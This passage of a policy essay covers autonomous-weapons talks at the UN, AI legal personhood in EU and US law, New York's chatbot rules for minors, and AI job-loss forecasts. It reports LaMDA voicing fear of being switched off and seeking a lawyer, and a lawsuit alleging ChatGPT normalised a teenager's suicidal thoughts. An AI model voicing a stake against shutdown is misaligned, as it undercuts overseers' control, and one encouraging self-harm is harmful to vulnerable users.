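In a working paper of 4 November, which Edwards summarises, the US government proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding document. It argued that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, that governments can update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for countries that ratified it and those that did not. It also denied that anyone had shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and said autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

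Arkin made that last argument in 2014, and campaigners need a good answer to it. The ICRC has a practical answer and a moral one. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes ICRC legal adviser Georgia Hinds on the practical problem that the machines can't judge a situation as a person does and may not recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Hinds also told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. The practical objection is strong now but could weaken with every new model. The moral one will last, although Rosendorf and colleagues found that most people set it aside once they hear that the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes.

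Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to the Agence France-Presse report in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Not all of that support was firm. Before the conference, France and Germany were among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable towards binding rules. During it, France asked for a "hybrid document" with some binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument". EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules along with the United States and Israel. In the final hours Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, all firm supporters of a treaty, softened their positions for fear of leaving with nothing.

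At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the 128 members announced a compromise. They will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under the laws of war, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. In effect, the conference kept the 2028 date from Schialer's proposal but not the protocol.

The ICRC (2026), which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted that the members had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. One campaigner called the deal a "nothing burger". By the campaign's own earlier standard, governments should have rejected it. A diplomat who took part was more positive, telling AFP that a protocol remained possible and that the mandate was at least short. The diplomat's view seems about right, since the supporters saved three years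 and the chance of a treaty compared with the American proposal, though they lost nearly everything else in their own.

JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to both American and Russian opposition. Russia did most of the visible obstruction, but the United States would have been unlikely to join a treaty even if Russia had not taken part in the talks.

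Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond "the limits of human control" (ICRC, 2026). Newspapers were still writing about killer robots, but the people who wanted a treaty had settled on talking about human control instead.

### What the ban on blinding lasers had going for it

Campaigners often point out that the CCW has preemptively banned a weapon before. In October 1995 its members agreed by consensus on a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Several countries had been developing such weapons and a Chinese company had begun to advertise one, but no army had used them widely in battle. *Losing Humanity* cited the protocol as a precedent.

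The campaign against autonomous weapons does resemble the one against blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC were prominent in both, and both asked governments to give up a weapon before it spread. The lasers also had a frightening image, but in their case it was accurate, since they do blind people and everyone can imagine being blinded.

The terms of the ban on blinding lasers suggest that it succeeded because militaries gave up only a minor weapon and kept an important technology, rather than because the case for it was accurate. The protocol prohibits only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept the lasers they valued, such as range finders and the beams that guide bombs, and the ban does not cover blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use. The Pentagon had opposed a ban for years and changed its policy only a few weeks before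 the final negotiations.

Autonomy is a capability that can be added to almost any weapon. Armies want it because autonomous weapons can work when the enemy jams their signals, and because it lets one person operate many machines. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. Inspectors would also struggle to verify a ban, because a software update could let the same drone operate without a human.

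The laser case also suggests that the consensus rule, which critics usually blame, doesn't block treaties by itself. The same rule applied in 1995 and didn't prevent a ban. It gives every member a veto, but a government uses its veto only when it has something to protect. It took both the rule and military interest to block the autonomous weapons treaty.

The inaccuracy of "killer robots" looks unimportant next to these obstacles. Nothing in the American working paper depends on the nickname, and a delegation that thinks existing law is sufficient will think so whatever newspapers call the weapons. If the name did any lasting harm to the negotiations, it did so by encouraging people to treat the weapons as one broad class to ban outright. The blinding laser protocol succeeded because its target was narrow. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, with looser limits on those that shoot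 at missiles and radars, would be closer to that model. The ICRC's proposal already has this form, though weapons that target people may be exactly what some armies now want.

Supporters can still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did when CCW talks disappointed them in the 1990s. Those negotiations, in which no country had a veto, produced the Ottawa Convention of 1997, and more than 160 countries joined. The United States never ratified it, but NPR notes that the country gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, so a treaty can influence countries that refuse to sign. Members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states did after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when they decided that they might need landmines after all.

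## Sentient machines and the law of personhood

The name "killer robots" had little effect on the legal argument in Geneva, because diplomats kept treating the subject as a matter of weapons and the laws of war. A framing can have more effect when it moves a problem into a different branch of law. Suppose a factory robot goes off course, leaves the building and hits somebody in the street. Lawyers could treat this as a product defect, as a risk the factory has to insure, or like an employee's mistake, for which the employer is liable. Under each approach, the victim can claim compensation from somebody able to pay. But if people see the robot as a being that made its own decision, they start to ask whether the robot is to blame, and then what rights it has.

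### Three questions that sound like one

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Whether something is sentient is a question of fact, though there is no agreed way to check this for AI. Something has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, so that people can wrong it and not just damage it. Whether something has moral status is an ethical question. Most philosophers think that a sentient being has at least some moral status, but they disagree about whether something that isn't sentient could have it too. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which legislatures and courts grant for practical reasons.

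Existing law treats sentience, legal protection and personhood separately. A company feels nothing, but it can own property, sue and commit crimes. A pig feels pain, and cruelty laws protect it, but it is still property. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights without having to believe it was conscious. Slave codes treated human beings as property even though nobody could seriously doubt that they suffered.

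In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, treated the three questions as one when he told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient. In long conversations with him, it had produced sentences about being aware of its existence and afraid of being switched off. Lemoine also said that it wanted Google to treat it as an employee rather than as property, and that he had found it a lawyer at its request. Google replied that its reviewers had found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and much evidence that it wasn't, and dismissed him in July. The transcripts were poor evidence, because a model trained on human writing will produce sentences like these whether or not it feels anything. But even if LaMDA did have feelings, it would not have needed a lawyer to be protected, since the law protects pigs without their having one.

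Lawmakers who mistakenly assume that personhood follows from sentience may try to prevent machine rights by declaring that machines can't feel. The same assumption can lead them into an unnecessary argument about consciousness when they only want to settle who pays for an accident.

### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017, members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, to propose rules on damage caused by robots. Their resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, addressed a dry legal problem, although it opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague.

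To get compensation, an injured person in Europe usually had to show that an owner, operator or user was at fault, meaning that they could have foreseen the harm and avoided it. A 1985 directive also made producers pay for defective products without fault, but only if the victim proved the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Parliament worried about robots that keep learning after their sale. If the owner could not have predicted what such a robot would do, and the robot had no defect when it left the factory, nobody would have to pay.

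Paragraph 59 of the resolution asked the Commission to study six possible solutions. Five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limits on liability for companies that paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Elsewhere, the resolution stated that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being.

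Fortune (2016) quoted an earlier, bolder draft as proposing electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", and reported that Patrick Schwarzkopf, of the German engineering association VDMA, thought this might happen in 50 years but not in 10. The final text dropped the word "rights", but by then people had been reading about robot rights for months.

In the spring of 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing legal personhood for robots. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* quotes their complaint that the resolution overvalued what even the most advanced robots could do, and that its picture of them was "distorted by science fiction" and by a few sensational press announcements. The letter also argued that if robots became persons on the model of human beings, they would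 acquire human rights, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans. According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), the signatories thought that the model of a company would not solve the liability problem either. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* reported the letter as a response to "plans to grant robots legal status".

Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who had drafted the resolution, replied that the Parliament had no such plans. According to Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she accused the signatories of having read only part of her report, which had merely asked the Commission to study the consequences of a legal status. She preferred to make whoever was best placed to prevent a risk pay for it. A few days later, in Leaders League's interview *Mady Delvaux-Stehres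 (European Parliament)* (2018), she explained that an "e-personality" would have worked a little like a company's legal personality. When nobody could be held liable for an accident, it would have been a way to raise money for the victim. She conceded that consumer groups reasonably worried that companies might take bigger risks if their products could be blamed instead.

Delvaux was right about the text. But while lawyers count companies as "persons", nearly everyone else uses the word to mean a human being, so the phrase led a typical reader to believe, falsely, that the Parliament wanted robots to have something like human rights. The framing was therefore misleading, although no sentence in paragraph 59 was false. The letter did little to correct the belief, since it argued at length against human rights for robots, which the final resolution had not proposed.

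The charge of science fiction was partly fair. The resolution treats it as settled that robots were becoming less like tools, which overstated what robots could do in 2017. But the signatories can't have had much evidence that press announcements were to blame. The most famous one, Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia, came eight months after the vote. Some of the resolution has also proved relevant. It discusses machines that choose whom to deal with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, and by 2026 companies were letting software agents do some of this.

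One signatory, a legal scholar at Utrecht University, gave a more modest reason for signing. In *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), the scholar acknowledges that the Parliament kept responsibility with humans for now, but concludes that paragraph 59(f) needed more cautious drafting and much more research. The scholar also asks how anyone would tell whether a robot "takes decisions", since even a simple program that applies fixed rules could be described that way.

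### What the Commission did instead

The Commission's AI strategy of 25 April 2018 did not mention electronic persons. In November 2019 the New Technologies Formation, an expert group advising the Commission on liability, explained why it did not want them. Its argument is better than the open letter's because it would still hold if robots became very capable.

If the law made a self-driving car liable for its own accidents, the car would need money, so somebody would have to insure it or give it assets. If that money did not cover a victim's losses, the victim would try to sue whoever benefited from the car, and the car's personhood would only have limited what that person owed. If the money did cover the losses, personhood would be a formality that left the victim no better off than under ordinary insurance. The group accepted that a legal person could in theory have duties and no rights,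 but such a person would be useless here because it could not own the money to pay for the damage.

The experts proposed to close the gap by other means. They reasoned that a hospital already pays when a doctor it employs makes a careless mistake, so it should also pay when a surgical robot fails in a comparable way. For machines that can do serious harm in public places, they wanted the operator to pay without proof of fault. They defined the operator as whoever benefits from the machine and controls its risk, which for some self-driving cars might be the company running the software rather than the owner. Producers would be liable for defects introduced by later updates, and victims would no longer have to prove a defect if doing so was disproportionately difficult.

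Some scholars thought the group had dismissed electronic persons too quickly. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment, objects to their "radical exclusion". Electronic persons may have a narrow use where several companies have contributed to a machine and nobody can determine which one caused the harm. But a compensation fund would serve the same purpose without requiring anyone to call the machine a person.

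In October 2020 the Parliament dropped the idea too. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, its members now called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. The draft law attached to their resolution stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, which are quite different things.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. In some cases courts would have presumed that an AI system had caused the damage unless the defendant showed otherwise, and they could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. One parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it, and EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) dates the official notice to 6 October 2025.

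A revised Product Liability Directive did pass. It treats software and AI as products and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and governments have until 9 December to write it into national law. With fewer than four months left, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries had made no known public progress.

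The Parliament had found a real problem, and European law now deals with part of it without creating electronic persons. It is hard to say whether the phrase delayed this. The expert group noted that the idea had proved highly controversial, but gave its own reasons for rejecting it. The phrase more clearly harmed the public debate in 2018, which was about one of six options, one that even Delvaux did not favour, while compulsory insurance and compensation funds got very little attention.

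### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a critique of these measures, counts nine states that had introduced or enacted such measures by the spring of 2026. Idaho enacted its law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. The essay describes such laws as denying that AI can have "consciousness, legal personhood, or moral status".

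That description merges separate issues. The three enacted laws deny personhood and make no claim about what AI can feel. They also weren't mainly about AI. Utah's law bars government bodies from recognising eleven kinds of thing as legal persons, including AI, bodies of water, plants, weather, animals and astronomical objects. The essay itself reports that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri had bills with the same list, and that the sponsor of the Washington bill introduced it three months after the vote on the Snohomish River, calling it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda". Idaho's legislature had adjourned for the year more than two months before Lemoine's story about LaMDA appeared, so that story can't explain Idaho's law either.

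Later bills were more directly about AI. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for House Bill 3546, which denies AI personhood. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, calls AI a man-made tool that should have no more rights than a hammer, and mentions stories of people trying to marry AI companions. He also wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto AI, which is the only one of these reasons that describes a harm a personhood law could prevent.

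### Reading the Ohio bill

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes furthest. Section 1357.02, the only one of its twelve sections that deals with sentience, declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbids anyone to grant them personhood or consider them to possess consciousness, self-awareness or "similar traits of living beings". Other sections bar AI from marrying, running a company or owning property.

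Under the separate liability rules, an AI system can't bear liability, and any attempt to hold it liable is void. The owner or user who "directed or employed" the system is responsible for any harm it causes, including harm from misuse. Developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions. Owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety. A company can't escape liability by calling its product "aligned" or "ethically trained". Owners or developers must notify the authorities when an AI system is involved in a death, a serious injury or major property damage.

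All of these rules would work the same if legislators deleted every word about sentience and consciousness, because none of them depends on what an AI system feels and the bill's definition of "person" already excludes AI. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, also sets out status, responsibility and liability under separate headings.

The liability rules also have problems. The bill covers any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" such as problem solving, which would include a chess program. It defines an owner as anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system, so a developer is also an owner. But it holds owners responsible for any harm and developers only for defects or negligence, so a judge would have to decide which rule applied. Users may have to pay damages, but the bill does not define "user", which could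 let some companies blame their customers even though the bill is meant to stop companies from blaming machines. Strohacker points out that it defines "emergent properties" and then never uses the term. The bill also protects parent companies unless the victim can show, for instance, that they deliberately left a subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.

### For and against

The argument for these laws is simple and quite strong. News From The States describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to outlaw "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. Late-night television joked about the bill's marriage ban, which its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, has defended as a way to keep AI from getting a spouse's power over money and medical decisions. Air Canada has already tried a version of the defence the bill would outlaw. When a Canadian customer sued the airline in a small-claims tribunal because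 its chatbot had given him wrong information about a bereavement fare, it argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal called this a remarkable submission and made the airline pay. Ordinary law was enough in that case, which makes a special statute look less urgent. Still, a clear rule has little downside and would spare future customers from having to argue the point.

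The Regulatory Review's essay objects that such laws give a permanent answer to an open scientific question. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". In April 2026 its researchers reported structures inside the model that resemble representations of emotions and affect its behaviour, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. The essay accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but notes that none of the bills provides for a review if that changes. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett answered that humans bear God's image.

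"Permanent" is too strong, since any legislature can repeal its own laws. But legislatures rarely revisit a settled subject without a reason, and the essay cites a worrying precedent. In 1996 Congress barred the federal disease-control agency from using funds to promote gun control. Research on gun violence remained legal, but its funding fell by 96 per cent. The state AI laws don't restrict research funding, as the essay concedes, so the parallel is loose.

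The objection applies much better to Ohio's declaration than to Idaho's law. Legislators who ban AI personhood are deciding how to organise rights and duties, and they can defend that decision whatever scientists find, just as they can keep pigs as legal property while knowing that pigs suffer. But the declaration that AI is not sentient is a factual claim, which a vote can't make true, and it might do some harm if officials later treated the question as closed.

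The essay suggests a law that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. It offers Britain's approach to animals as a model. Contrary to the essay's account, the British law of 2022 lists the animals it covers, but ministers can add to the list, and a standing committee reports on whether policy takes animals' welfare into account. A similar arrangement would suit AI, though the simplest improvement to the Ohio bill would be to delete the declaration.

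Most of the newer bills have not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Maynard's bill stalled in the state Senate. It expired with the session, so he would have to start again in 2027, and he has said that he may bring back some of his ideas. The Ohio Legislature records three committee hearings on that state's bill in October and November 2025. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, the bill was still in committee in April 2026, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends on 31 December. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law in court in 2026, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

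### Rules about the impression of a person

A statute that declares a chatbot nonsentient does not help a teenager who becomes attached to it. Gioino (2026), *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*, includes figures from the governor's office on teenagers' use of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to sustain something like a relationship. In the survey behind those figures, by the campaign group Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion, and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. Makers of these chatbots can decide how far the programs talk like a person.

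New York first tried disclosure. According to WSHU (2025), the state's 2025 law requires companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. It also requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis centre.

In late October 2026 New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much more detailed law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) counts a dozen "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Gioino adds that the ban covers users whose age a company hasn't confirmed. With either group, a chatbot may not pose as a real person, claim to be alive or have human emotions, or claim a romantic, personal or professional relationship with the user. The law also bans flattery designed to keep children engaged, unprompted emotional questions,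 encouragement to keep secrets from parents, sexually explicit material, and the promotion of suicide or eating disorders. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation and make a company destroy data it collected unlawfully and any models trained on that data.

This fits the harm much better than a declaration about sentience. It controls the sentences a child actually reads, and an investigator can check a transcript for them. It also avoids the scientific question, because a company breaks the rule by letting the chatbot claim emotions, whether or not anyone can prove that it has none. (If a future system did have emotions, the law would forbid it to tell a child so, but that is a small cost and legislators could change the rule.)

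Even people who know a chatbot is a program can become dependent on it, and a reminder every three hours gives them no new information. Alex Bores, who sponsored the law in the state Assembly, argued for it by citing Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot brought up suicide far more often than he did and made his suicidal thoughts seem normal. If that is true, the harm came from what the chatbot wrote, and labeling every message "software" would not have made it less dangerous. The bans on promoting self-harm and encouraging secrecy would therefore probably do more for a boy in Raine's position than the ban on claiming to be human. The Ohio bill might do less than either, since a company could argue that the user had directed the chatbot, and the family would have to prove negligence or a defective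 design.

The New York law has weak points too. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that several of its categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, a tutoring program that praises a correct answer pleases the child and may also keep the child engaged. Age checks will also affect adults. The law requires an alternative to showing a government ID, but some people will still have to give personal information to companies they don't trust. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports significant opposition from technology and business groups, who may well argue in court that the state is restricting speech. That question is open, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over another boy's death, declined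 to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

These rules have done better politically than the personhood bills. HPPR lists Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon, a mix of Republican and Democratic states, among those that passed chatbot laws in 2026. The White House has discouraged states from regulating AI but said it would not target laws that protect children. Idaho, which denied chatbots legal personhood in 2022, passed a law in 2026 that limits how they may behave with children.

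## Mass unemployment forecasts and labour laws

Nobody can check a forecast of mass unemployment until its deadline, whereas an inspector can read a chatbot's transcript to see whether it claimed to be human. By the deadline, a law inspired by the forecast may have been in force for years. Unemployment forecasts usually come with qualifications about which jobs are at risk, how soon and how certainly. People who repeat the forecasts tend to drop the qualifications, because a shorter claim is easier to remember and often more alarming. The two best-known figures about AI and jobs lost their qualifications this way.

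### What the 47 per cent measured

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated how likely it was that computers could do the work of each of 702 American occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to relate those labels to features of each job, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it required, and used it to estimate a probability for all 702. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 per cent, and about 47 per cent of American employees worked in high-risk occupations.

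The figure is therefore a share of workers in certain occupations, not a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs will disappear. It included every worker in an occupation that scored 71 per cent and none in an occupation that scored 69 per cent. Frey and Osborne estimated what was technically possible over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, which depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance.

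Officials soon made the claim sound firmer. In November 2015 Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, used the same method to suggest that automation put up to 15 million British jobs at risk, and newspapers reported that robots threatened 15 million jobs. A White House report of December 2016 gave researchers' estimates of "threatened jobs over the next decade or two" as 9 to 47 per cent. To its credit, it included the low estimate, which came from economists who looked at individual workers' tasks instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. But its wording presented a loose guess about timing as a definite period, and described jobs that machines might be able to do as threatened. The popular version of the claim was that robots would take half of all jobs within 20 years.

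By 2025 American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. That counts against the popular version but not against the study, which never predicted a fall in employment. The study's ranking of occupations has proved less accurate. Researchers looking for job losses from AI now start with software developers, but the study gave developers of application software about a 4 per cent probability of automation, compared with 99 per cent for telemarketers. The low figure for developers rested on the assumption that computers would struggle with originality.

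### How one executive became "experts"

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in an interview with the news site Axios that AI could wipe out roughly half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as summarised in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). He added that unemployment could rise to between 10 and 20 per cent in one to five years.

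"Entry-level" is the easiest of these conditions to lose. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, describes Amodei as predicting the possible loss of "half of white-collar jobs" and an unemployment rate of 20 per cent. If one white-collar job in five is entry-level, that is five times as many lost jobs as in the original forecast. The review also leaves out the deadline and the lower end of the range. It was written by careful economists and is subtitled *Separating AI hype from reality*, so the omissions were probably not deliberate.

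*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, as saying that "experts project" that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Hawley kept the "could", the range and the longer deadline from Amodei's forecast, but he presented what looks like a personal estimate as the finding of several specialists. His listeners would reasonably assume that economists had studied the question and reached this answer, but most economists who had studied it were reporting much smaller effects.

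Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went further in a press release, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). It names Amodei, but describes his forecast as one of unemployment not seen since the Great Depression, and its headline accuses AI companies of threatening "Great-Depression levels of mass unemployment". American unemployment reached about 25 per cent in 1933, higher than any figure Amodei mentioned. It also reached 10 per cent in 2009 and nearly 15 per cent in April 2020, so the country has recently experienced unemployment in the lower half of his range. The press release adds that AI has already caused layoffs at banks, and links to a January 2024 Reuters story about a quarterly loss at Citigroup, which was cutting jobs at the time as part of a corporate overhaul.

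Some critics discount Amodei's warning because his company sells AI and benefits when people believe AI can do the work of half the junior office staff. This conflict of interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. In the same interview, Amodei suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3 per cent of their revenue, and admitted that this was not in his economic interest.

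### What the employment data show

The forecast's shortest deadline, one year, passed in May 2026 without a sharp rise in unemployment, and its longest runs until 2030. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November, even though employers cut jobs when they had been expected to add 90,000. The labour force is about 170 million, so some 10 million more people would have to be out of work for the rate to reach 10 per cent.

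Most of the evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with data up to June 2026 from the payroll company ADP. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

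The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups therefore ended up about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

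This finding, too, could easily be reported without its conditions. A headline saying that AI had destroyed 19 per cent of young people's jobs would be wrong because the gap applies only to exposed occupations, part of it comes from growth elsewhere, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Comparing the headline figures from successive versions of the study would also mislead, because they measure different things. Earlier versions reported gaps of 13 and 16 per cent after adjusting for changes at each firm, while the new version leads with the unadjusted gap, which was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

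Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons to suspect that AI contributes to the gap. It kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI more to replace tasks than to assist with them. The gap also remains when technology companies are excluded. But it shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they acknowledge that the adjusted estimates have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

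According to SIEPR, two papers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT was released. Language models could do little office work in 2022, so AI is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. It is a better explanation for what happened from 2024 onwards, when models had improved and many more firms were using them.

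Researchers in other countries have found similar patterns. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending as well, and firms that used AI heavily employed about as many people as comparable firms. South Korea's central bank found a steep decline in employment among young workers, according to the Korea Times' *AI-exposed sectors see sharp drop in youth employment* (2026).

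In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people ask Anthropic's chatbot to do and compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. They detected no change in employment, but found that real wage growth had fallen by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that used AI most. The ADP study found nearly the opposite, with changes in employment and hardly any in base pay. The results may be partly compatible, since an average across all ages can hide a loss among people under 26. But Edlich and Slok also found the biggest wage effect among service workers, whom a chatbot would not obviously affect first.

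In SIEPR's figures, unemployment since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The size of AI's effect on jobs is therefore still disputed. Estimates for young workers in exposed occupations range from almost nothing to a 19 per cent gap, and nobody has found economy-wide losses close to those forecast.

### Counting the layoffs that employers blame on AI

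Politicians and journalists more often cite the number of job cuts that American employers attribute to AI. Employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the cuts they announced. Giella takes this figure from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. The firm counted 54,694 such cuts in the same months of 2025.

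The number of job cuts blamed on AI more than doubled in 2026, but their share of all announced cuts rose faster because the total fell. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the total at 692,510 in the first 11 months of 2026, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for May explains that federal workforce reductions had pushed the 2025 totals to historic highs. Had the total not fallen, the cuts blamed on AI in 2026 would have made up 12 per cent of it.

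The number is small compared with all layoffs in the United States. The government's monthly survey of employers produced an estimate of 1.7 million layoffs and dismissals for July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), and 1.6 million for September, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). At that pace, about 18 million people lost their jobs in 11 months, and the cuts blamed on AI amount to less than 1 per cent of those losses.

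The two sources measure different things, so the comparison shows only the rough scale. Challenger counts planned job cuts, some of which companies will carry out over years or by not replacing people who leave. The official survey counts layoffs that have happened, including the end of seasonal jobs and dismissals for misconduct. But if AI were putting people out of work on a large scale, the official figures ought to show it. Employers laid off or dismissed about 1.8 million people a month between 2016 and 2019, or 1.2 per cent of employees, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2025). By October 2026 the rate was 1 per cent, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), which also found that openings had jumped in finance and professional services, two of the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI.

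Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that Challenger records the reasons employers give and does not independently measure the causes. Employers may have an incentive to blame AI falsely, because investors like to hear that a company is automating and because adopting AI sounds better than having hired too many people in 2021. Critics call this false attribution AI-washing. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, so AI is a cause of those layoffs even though no software has taken over the workers' jobs.

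Employers may also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, since blaming it can anger the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention. Managers themselves may not know what caused the job cuts if AI let ten people do the work of twelve in the same year that sales fell. Neither source counts graduates whom companies never hired, though the ADP study suggests that they account for most of the effect.

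### Laws that ask employers for the reason

The case for laws that make employers disclose the role of AI in layoffs depends least on whether the forecasts are right. The reports might give early notice of mass unemployment or show that it isn't coming, and filling in a form takes little effort.

American law requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and in 2025 New York became the first state to ask on its notices whether AI was involved. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the year after the change. This is surprising, because employers across the country attributed about one in 20 announced job cuts to AI in 2025. Companies may be giving investors and the state different explanations. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Employers also gain nothing by answering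 yes and may get bad publicity.

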